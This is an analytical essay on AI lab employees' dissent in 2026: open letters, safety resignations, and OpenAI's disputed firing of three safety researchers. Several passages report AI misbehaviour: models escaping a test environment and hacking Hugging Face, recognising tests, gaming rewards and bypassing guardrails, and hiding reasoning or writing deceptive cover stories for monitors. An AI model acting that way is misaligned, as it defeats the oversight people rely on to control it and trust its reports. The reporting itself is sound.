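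More than 40 OpenAI employees had already signed the letter when Altman told staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic, so the letter briefly matched their employer's stated position. But within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI signed its own deal and seemed to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected, which left the signatories publicly at odds with Altman. He later apologised for the deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but by then customers had boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee had resigned, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to his reversal.

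In March more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, notes that they signed in a personal capacity. The signatories argued that blacklisting Anthropic would hurt the whole American industry, and no lab wants the government to be able to do the same to it. Their employers may therefore have been quite content with the brief, which would make signing it less risky than helping a competitor in court sounds.

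The judge blocked most of the designation that month, noting that outside briefs had described a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety. She ruled the blacklisting illegal in August, but the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products anyway.

Google staff opposed their employer much more directly in April. More than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a deal for classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google went ahead with the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

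The dispute was partly about safeguards. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Nolan quotes a legal researcher who reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. If so, Google's safety claims about those safeguards would not hold for this customer.

In 2018 a similar revolt had helped persuade Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the new contract, and that some hadn't heard of the letter, which by then had around a thousand signatures. The silence of the rest of Google's staff is therefore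 weak evidence that they approved.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest of these letters, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. It warns that once AI automates AI research, progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version of the page lists 1,171 employees as signatories, and Willison later counted 1,324.

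The petition's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the petition doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

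This hardly counts as dissent. The signatories say competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone, which is also the labs' explanation for continuing. They leave the next step to the government, and any resulting rules would bind rivals too. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects from the left that the industry's seemingly contradictory letters point toward the same future.

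The wording was a compromise that people could sign whether they expected catastrophe or merely wanted a contingency plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks it struck about the best available balance between how much a letter says and who will sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, called it "softpedaling" and complained that "emerging risks" could refer equally to today's security problems and to the replacement of humanity. Both have a point, because the vague wording attracted signatures but made it harder for outsiders to know what each signatory believes.

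The personal comments are more informative. The early version of the page had 76, about one for every 15 signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, was shocked by the recent pace of progress. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

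These comments are evidence that the risk is real, because the people who wrote them see the technology up close and wrote more than they needed to. The comments are weaker evidence about any one lab, because hardly any of the published criticism is about what the writer's own employer did.

Signing a mass letter carries little risk for several reasons. Suppose a lab would dismiss at most ten people over a letter, because losing more would disrupt its work, and would pick them at random. Each of 13 signatories would then face up to a 77% chance of dismissal, while each of 1,171 would face a chance below 1%. People can also wait to see what happens to the first signatories before they sign. When the chief executive has signed, an engineer risks nothing by doing the same and might find it awkward to refuse.

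The signatures fit this explanation. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn's employee numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic was the only one of the three whose chief executive was among the leading signatories. But Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, so the difference may have little to do with what employees risked by signing.

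A large number of signatures makes a concern hard to dismiss as the obsession of a few malcontents, and may also have helped change the companies' positions. Curi reports that researchers and other employees say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, and the company recently backed an auditing bill in California. OpenAI, however, attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology.

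A lab's failure to punish the signatories of an open letter is better evidence that it tolerates criticism if the letter was hostile than if the company had endorsed it. Suppose outsiders think a lab is equally likely to be open or closed to criticism, and that an open lab would leave the signatories of a hostile letter alone nine times out of ten, and a closed lab three times out of ten. If nobody suffers for signing, the chance that the lab is open rises from 50% to 75%. But both kinds of lab would leave people alone for signing a letter the company had endorsed, so in that case the chance stays at 50%.

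The April letter at Google is therefore a better test of tolerance than "Pacing the Frontier", despite having fewer signatures. Nolan mentioned no reprisals against its signers. But she was writing only a week after it appeared, and a company can pass someone over for promotion long after press coverage ends.

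## Resignations and what the people who left gave up

An employee who resigns over safety can't share the risk with many co-signatories, as someone who signs an open letter can. Resigning means giving up a salary and any unvested shares, and doing it publicly may put off future employers. But people who leave AI labs for ordinary reasons give up the same salary and shares. Outsiders should therefore judge how strongly someone believes a warning by what that person lost by speaking out, beyond what they would have lost by leaving quietly.

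### Leike and Kokotajlo, 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. That complaint was fairly specific, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI used its chips, but journalists knew to ask whether the team had received its share. Within days Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never had.

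Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The same week, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike had spoken while OpenAI's exit terms were still in force, so he may have put vested shares at risk. But he joined Anthropic before the end of the month, and criticising OpenAI is unlikely to have hurt his chances there.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left in April. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him vested shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept the shares because OpenAI backed down a few weeks later, but he had no way of knowing it would when he refused.

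Kokotajlo could have left OpenAI and kept his $1.7 million in shares if he had signed the non-disparagement agreement. He gave them up to stay free to criticise the company, which someone who only wanted a different job would not have done.

Outsiders had no way to check Kokotajlo's stated reason for leaving, but he later made a claim that could be verified. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Kokotajlo had heard about the test from others, so he could have been sincere and still wrong. He went on to start the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read forecast *AI 2027*.

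### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that the "world is in peril" from a "whole series of interconnected crises", only one of which was AI. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he was proud of his work there but had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Readers couldn't tell whether he meant that Anthropic had dropped a safeguard or that people in general fall short of their ideals.

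He planned to move back to the UK and study poetry, so he probably wasn't trying to impress a rival lab. But someone who wants to write poetry also gives up less by leaving AI than someone who hoped to stay in the field.

In the same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced in a New York Times essay that she had resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on this material could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Anyone can check whether ChatGPT shows advertisements, which Altman had called a "last resort" in 2024. Her suspicion that OpenAI was already bending its principles to keep people using the product is much harder to check.

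The week before, Altman had defended advertising as a way to keep access free, but he was responding to a mocking commercial from Anthropic. Hitzig's essay is useful evidence about how OpenAI weighs revenue against its users' interests. It has little bearing on whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, spent about three years on pre-training research. He started at OpenAI in 2023 and moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered the more cautious lab, according to CTV News. On 8 September 2026 he resigned in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives".

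He had a different complaint about each lab. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary and urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

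According to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, many of the most prominent researchers who left with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped make the models more capable. This makes it somewhat less likely that he took the job because he already feared AI. He told TIME that he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and wasn't under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

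#### What it cost him

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. TechSpot dates his move to July, which would make his stay little more than two months. Either way, he left with no Anthropic shares. The company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that, according to Nolan, could approach $2 trillion, so even a small grant might have been worth a lot.

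However, the sacrifice was probably smaller than it looks. Suppose Anthropic had granted him $4 million in shares over four years, with the first $500,000 vesting after six months. By leaving after four months, he would have given up $4 million on paper, but he would have done the work for only about $333,000 of it. The rest was pay for years of work that he was now free to do elsewhere. He would also have lost the shares if he had left quietly. Leaving two months before the first shares vested shows that he was in a hurry to go, but it doesn't show why.

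Coxon argued that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still had shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if dire warnings make AI companies look more valuable, as some critics believe. His shares would lose value if the warnings led to a ban. He might also gain from a warning that damaged only Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he criticised both companies and was arguably harsher about OpenAI's staff.

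His decision to leave the industry is better evidence of sincerity, since few labs would hire someone who had publicly called for a ban on their main activity. But he did gain publicity. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes him as going from obscure researcher to notable critic overnight. Fame is also useful for the work he told TIME he hoped to do, which was similar to that of the AI Futures Project.

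He said in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) that he hadn't hoped for a big response. But according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. He presumably wanted some attention, since he talked to a national newspaper in advance, but he could hardly have expected 169 million views in five days.

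#### What he saw and what he predicted

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He reported mostly on what people in the labs believe and discuss, based on his own experience. He had heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they toned down for the press. He told ABC News that conversations about the big risks came up around twice a week in every part of the company. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead, and said that models "know when they're being tested".

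His other claims were predictions. He expected that labs under pressure to race would "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process", and that AI would soon speed up its own development. In October he told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

Coxon's charge that neither company acts responsibly may seem to conflict with the fact that he saw no compromise on safety, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, resolves most of the conflict. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he never called it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. One can hold these views about a lab that follows all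 its own rules, but many people who saw only the first post must have assumed that he had caught Anthropic breaking them.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". That is largely true of the forecasts, but the departing employee's account of what staff believe is easier to check. Within a day, colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed that the fear is widespread there, though this doesn't show that it is justified.

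#### How the labs replied

OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo. *'Gambling with our lives'*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, reports that Anthropic also referred CNN to an employee's post. The post noted that the company's risk report acknowledges the danger but gives current models little chance of gaining such power. This reply addresses current models, but Coxon was mainly worried about their successors.

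A lab leader's agreement with a departing critic is weak evidence of the lab's commitment to safety unless the lab then gives something up. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon called the essay "a substantial step". But paddo points out that Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman had also agreed with Leike in the week that OpenAI disbanded Leike's team.

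### Comparing the five

| Person | What speaking out cost | How specific the claim was | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Possibly vested shares, but a rival soon hired him | Fairly specific: his team lacked computing power | OpenAI's public promise, and through journalists whether it kept it |
| Kokotajlo | Expected to lose vested shares worth about $1.7 million | Vague at first, later specific about a test in India | The test, which Microsoft eventually confirmed |
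| Sharma | Little that is publicly known beyond the job | Vague | Almost nothing |
| Hitzig | Little that is publicly known beyond the job | Specific about advertising | The advertisements, but not OpenAI's motives |
| Coxon | Future work at AI labs; he would have lost his unvested shares anyway | Specific about beliefs inside the labs, vague about misconduct | What colleagues believe, but not most of the forecasts |

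Kokotajlo made the clearest sacrifice, but the claim of his that outsiders could best confirm was second-hand. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see Hitzig's main subject for themselves, regardless of what she gave up.

A sacrifice is evidence that people are sincere, but whether they are right depends on what they saw and how well they interpreted it. Suppose 40% of a lab's researchers would think a safety claim unsound if it were unsound, and 20% would think so even if it were sound. An outsider who is 70% confident in the claim learns for certain that one researcher, picked at random, thinks it unsound. The outsider's confidence should fall to 54%. Even an enormous sacrifice by that researcher could not lower it further, because a sacrifice can at most prove that the belief is sincere. A genuine test result that was ten times as likely to exist if the claim were unsound as if it were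 sound would lower confidence from 70% to 19%, even if the person who released it lost nothing.

Coxon told TIME that many of his former colleagues agreed with him about the danger but stayed because they thought the race would go on regardless and they could at least make their own work as safe as possible. Those who stayed may be just as sincere as he is.

Audience size is no better as evidence that a warning is accurate. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, although Lichtenberg considers the two nearly identical. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made the audience receptive, and that people may have found the warning more plausible simply because they kept seeing it. He points out that repetition can have this effect whether a warning is true or false.

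### The people who stay

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even after its customers could use trucks instead. The customers who would have complained loudest switched, and the railway could afford to lose their business because the state would cover its losses.

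Resignations can make public dissent at a lab less likely without making the lab any safer. If ten employees each have an independent 20% chance of objecting publicly to an unsound claim, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. If six of them resign, that chance falls to 59%.

Departures may have reduced open debate about risk at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and Leike later followed them. Coxon told TIME that staff at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded and had many more people who were there for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. He attributed the guardedness partly to leaks at OpenAI, which made candid discussion difficult, but losing the most worried staff would have had a similar effect. An outsider who ranked labs by how much their staff complain might therefore mark Anthropic down because worried people had moved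 there from OpenAI.

Hirschman also noticed that people can still be affected by some problems after they leave. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town with bad public schools, and a researcher who quits a lab for fear of human extinction is no safer afterwards. Such people have a reason to keep complaining from outside. Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the witnesses announced for the New York hearing included Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but their inside knowledge becomes more dated with each new model.

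### How many resignations are a lot?

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement at the leading labs since 2023. To interpret this apparent pattern, an outsider needs to know how many such events to expect if nothing unusual were wrong.

Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, 10% of them leave each year, and 1% of those who leave publicly criticise the lab's safety even when the lab is well run. Outsiders should then expect four such resignations a year, and by chance would see six or more in about one year out of five. If the lab grows to 12,000 people, the expected number rises to 12 with no change in how it treats safety.

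Outsiders mostly lack the figures for this calculation. They hear about the person who leaves with a warning but not about the hundreds who leave for another job or for family reasons. Some of those people were content with the lab's safety work. Others were worried but had signed an agreement not to speak, wanted to work in the industry again, or disliked publicity. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the number of public resignations whether few employees are worried or whether most worried employees stay quiet.

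Turnover within a single team is more informative. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had shrunk from about 30 people to 16. At 10% turnover, a team of 30 would lose about three people a year. The estimate came from a critic, and OpenAI had reorganised the work in the meantime, but ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain a loss that large. If labs published how many people leave each year, both among safety staff and in the rest of the company, outsiders wouldn't have to rely on estimates from former employees.

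### When a lab lets a critic leave in peace

Once an employee has resigned, the lab can no longer punish them by firing them. It can still try to take back their vested shares, sue them over confidential information or try to discredit them.

Anthropic had few of these options with Coxon. He had no vested shares, he spoke mostly about beliefs and forecasts, and the company's policy ruled out contracts that would stop him from raising safety concerns. A lawsuit would have kept the story in the news just before the company sold shares to the public. Even a lab with a lot to hide would probably have left him alone, so Anthropic deserves little credit for its restraint. It deserves somewhat more for committing to its contract policy beforehand, when it couldn't know who would rely on it.

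OpenAI has more power over him because he still owns its shares and has publicly called the company irresponsible. Letting him sell his shares on the same terms as other former employees would be better evidence that the company tolerates dissent, if outsiders find out.

The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is Coxon's statement that he had seen no compromise on safety and that people debated the risks openly. He had every reason to mention misconduct if he had seen any, so his statement is more credible than the same one from the company's press office. But he spent only a few months there, in pre-training, and may never have seen how its leaders handled an unwelcome test result or decided what to redact from a risk report.

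## Employees who criticise their lab and stay, and those who are fired

A lab can do little to a critic who has resigned, but it can dismiss a current employee, withhold a promotion or cut off access to sensitive work. Criticism by people who stay is therefore the most direct test of what a lab will tolerate. In the autumn of 2026, the two leading labs seemed to respond to such criticism in opposite ways. Senior researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning in September, and at least one of them seems to have kept his job. On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who believe it punished them for being outspoken or for working closely with outsiders.

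### The Anthropic staff who agreed with Coxon

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Within a day of Coxon's resignation, he wrote on X that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios also quotes him as writing that Anthropic was trying its best, but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to" do so. Samuel Marks, who leads work on how people can supervise such systems, added that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction could happen in the next few years. He thought more senior employees were generally more worried.

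The 10% figure is a personal guess that nobody can check. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful, because he runs the work in question and would be among the first to know if a plan existed. Safety researchers do have an interest in persuading people that their field needs more money, but he could have argued for that without saying something that reflects badly on his own team.

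However, the admission didn't contradict any safety claim in Anthropic's risk report, which covered current models rather than those in the distant future. An employee who wrote that the risk report was wrong would have tested Anthropic's tolerance much more.

When reporters asked about Coxon, Anthropic defended its safeguards and its current models. Amodei, its chief executive, then published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Hubinger posted in response that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". By mid-September the two men were saying much the same thing in public, so Anthropic would have found it hard to justify punishing Hubinger. He couldn't have been sure of this when he first endorsed Coxon, so his endorsement is some evidence that he either trusted the company or didn't much mind the risk.

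He probably kept his post, since Mills still called him Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. In early October, Curi described the endorsements as a remarkable show of solidarity and mentioned no reprisals. But he could have lost influence or access while keeping his title.

The investor Azeem Azhar suggested another way to test Anthropic's sincerity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk had better appear in the company's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so a statement there carries more legal risk than a post on X. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, because leaving one out is more dangerous than including it, so outsiders would learn more from a missing warning than from one that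 appears.

### Why labs put up with outspoken researchers

Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives, shape policy and complicate the labs' dealings with Washington. In her most concrete example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they softened OpenAI's attitude to regulation, which fits the company's support for a transparency bill in Illinois. At Anthropic, researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

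A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The source had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, so the complaint lends some support to the researchers' own account. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner, and other sources told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Pressure from staff could explain Brockman's decision, but so could a wider political backlash against AI.

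If the researchers did change these decisions, their dissent wasn't staged, since staged dissent doesn't change what a lab decides. But these decisions were about politics, and Curi gives no example of researchers getting a safety claim corrected or a model's release delayed.

Labs may tolerate internal critics only because they can't replace them, which would make the tolerance weak evidence of honesty. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. Dismissing one critic might also drive away colleagues who agree.

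Why critics feel safe matters less to someone judging a particular model. If ten researchers have seen the test results and could all object without fear, their silence is reassuring whether they feel safe because the lab protects critics on principle or because a rival would hire them within a week. But safety that depends on rivals' demand for researchers may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI to automate some of the work of developing models, and researchers will lose bargaining power if AI can do more of their jobs.

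Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart by looking at how a lab treats critics it could easily replace, such as junior testers, but journalists are less likely to notice what happens to these critics.

The three people OpenAI dismissed were hard to replace. Together they had started a cross-industry paper on reading models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One would expect OpenAI to dismiss them anyway if they had seriously broken the rules, but also if it valued safety researchers less than the people who make its models more capable.

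### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI initially said the three employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and that everyone was "left guessing where the line is".

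OpenAI replied the next morning. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations.

The company gave the public the same general explanation for all three dismissals. Each of the three, however, described hearing a different reason in private:

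| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by that person's account | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Researched how to monitor models' reasoning; technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
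| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked with other labs on keeping models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from materials and kept his managers informed |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

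The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited their handling of information, but they disagree about nearly everything else. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it or any rules the three broke. The letter also provides little documentation, although Korbak could not produce a written reason if he never received one.

OpenAI's statements are also hard to reconcile. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to contact with METR, but Korbak says this was the only reason he heard. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests this work was at least part of the problem.

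Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because a request to remove access to an inbox normally leaves a record and the executive would know whether she reported the email promptly. But OpenAI holds the records, and the executive presumably still works there.

The two sides hardly disagree about the risk itself. The letter asks OpenAI to give outside evaluators the access it had promised, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to let staff talk openly with outside safety groups. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. The company's chief scientist had already warned that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was fragile and getting worse. So outsiders can take the warning about monitoring seriously without deciding who is right about the dismissals.

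### What came out later

Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview to Roose and Newton (2026), in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, and repeated their claim that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relays a later report that during the investigation OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal, with messages set to disappear. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI had allowed to examine records of the Hugging Face hack alongside METR.

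Somebody leaking secrets would probably use disappearing messages, but many people who care about privacy use them out of habit. They also remove evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the charge. If the report is accurate, it explains why OpenAI became suspicious better than what the researchers did wrong.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

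The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give evaluators much more limited access. On 16 November the company announced a pilot programme with four outside organisations, including METR (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised in September.

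In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and approved of the partners, but agreed that the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment. So the researchers' worst fear didn't come true, though their lesser one arguably did. This doesn't show that the dismissals were a pretext, because a company that sincerely believed its staff had mishandled secrets would also become more careful about giving outsiders access.

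### Telling a justified dismissal from a reprisal

Neither OpenAI's vague explanation nor the researchers' denials settle whether the firings were justified. OpenAI may have good reasons for being vague, since describing the information could reveal it and accusing named people of specific misconduct could lead to a lawsuit. A company that simply wanted to get rid of critics would also be vague, and would also announce a thorough investigation. People who had leaked secrets would probably deny it too.

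Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't. A request to publish the full findings would be a stronger sign of confidence, because someone who had leaked secrets would have much more to lose from publication. Likewise, OpenAI could let an independent investigator read the evidence and publish a conclusion, which an honest company would have less reason to fear than one that had invented a pretext.

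Even proof of a violation wouldn't settle whether the dismissals were reprisals. If 40 employees had sent outsiders the same kind of message and OpenAI had dismissed only the three closest to safety groups, the dismissals would be reprisals even though the violations were real. Outsiders therefore need to know what happened to other people who did the same thing. The lawmakers asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, but they could also usefully have asked which employees broke the same rules and kept their jobs.

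According to the letter, the researchers' conduct had been normal a month earlier. If so, OpenAI either changed its rules without making this clear or began to enforce rules it had previously ignored. Either could have an innocent explanation, since the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and, by the researchers' own account, OpenAI was writing policies as it went along.

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She may have been thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers after removing sensitive material. He also said he had annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI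 cited the memo when it dismissed him. The company denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

The two cases are strikingly similar, but both are ambiguous, and together they still don't make a clear case. Safety researchers often need outside advice about confidential work, so they will sometimes get into trouble for sharing information even at a lab that treats them fairly. The pattern would be more suspicious if OpenAI dismissed outspoken safety staff for such breaches more often than it dismissed others who handled equally sensitive material.

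### How a disputed firing changes later silence

Most OpenAI employees, like outsiders, don't know why the three lost their jobs. If the company had explained which rule they broke, colleagues could avoid breaking it and continue to speak about everything else. The lack of an explanation has a chilling effect, because a cautious person will avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including legitimate conversations with evaluators.

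An employee who has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that criticising the lab carries a 1% chance of dismissal faces an expected loss of $20,000 for speaking up. If the firings raise that estimate to 5%, the expected loss rises to $100,000, even if managers never intended to frighten anyone.

The effect on outsiders depends on how much dissent they think the firings have suppressed. In the earlier example of an open lab, silence raised confidence in a claim from 70% to 84%. If outsiders think the firings are equally likely to have had no effect on dissent or to have suppressed four-fifths of it, silence raises confidence to only about 77%. The same applies even if the dismissals were entirely justified, because the effect depends on how the remaining staff interpret them. Secrecy therefore reduces trust in even an honest lab's later claims.

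It is hard to measure how much employees have been deterred from speaking out. The main witnesses are the three researchers, who have an interest in the answer, and a frightened employee is unlikely to tell a newspaper. OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns is weak evidence, since it would say the same if it did. Clear rules would help more. The protocols for the November pilot at least cover employees' discussions with assessors, but Redwood Research is not one of the four organisations taking part.

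Silence at OpenAI had already misled people before the dismissals. According to the lawmakers, who cited The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so models could ship on time. Outsiders learned of the warnings only after the hack.

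The two employees seem to have been right. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the hack more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring could have helped, although an attack is easier to catch when you already know about it. The episode is also a reason to give less weight to Curi's account of researchers' power, because these two couldn't get executives to slow down a test, even if OpenAI's staff may have helped to stop a political donation.

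### Doubts that came out without names

Seven weeks after the dismissals became public, Mills published her report on employees' doubts about unreleased models. Her sources said that training by trial and error rewards models for passing tests, and that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety guardrails. They also said that the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher feared that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

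The second problem matches the fired researchers' warning about monitoring, but it may not independently confirm it, because readers can't rule out that some of those researchers or their close colleagues were among Mills's sources. She had more than two dozen sources, but she doesn't say how many came from each company or how many had seen the tests themselves. Some of those who described the debates over whether to release or train new models worked outside the labs.

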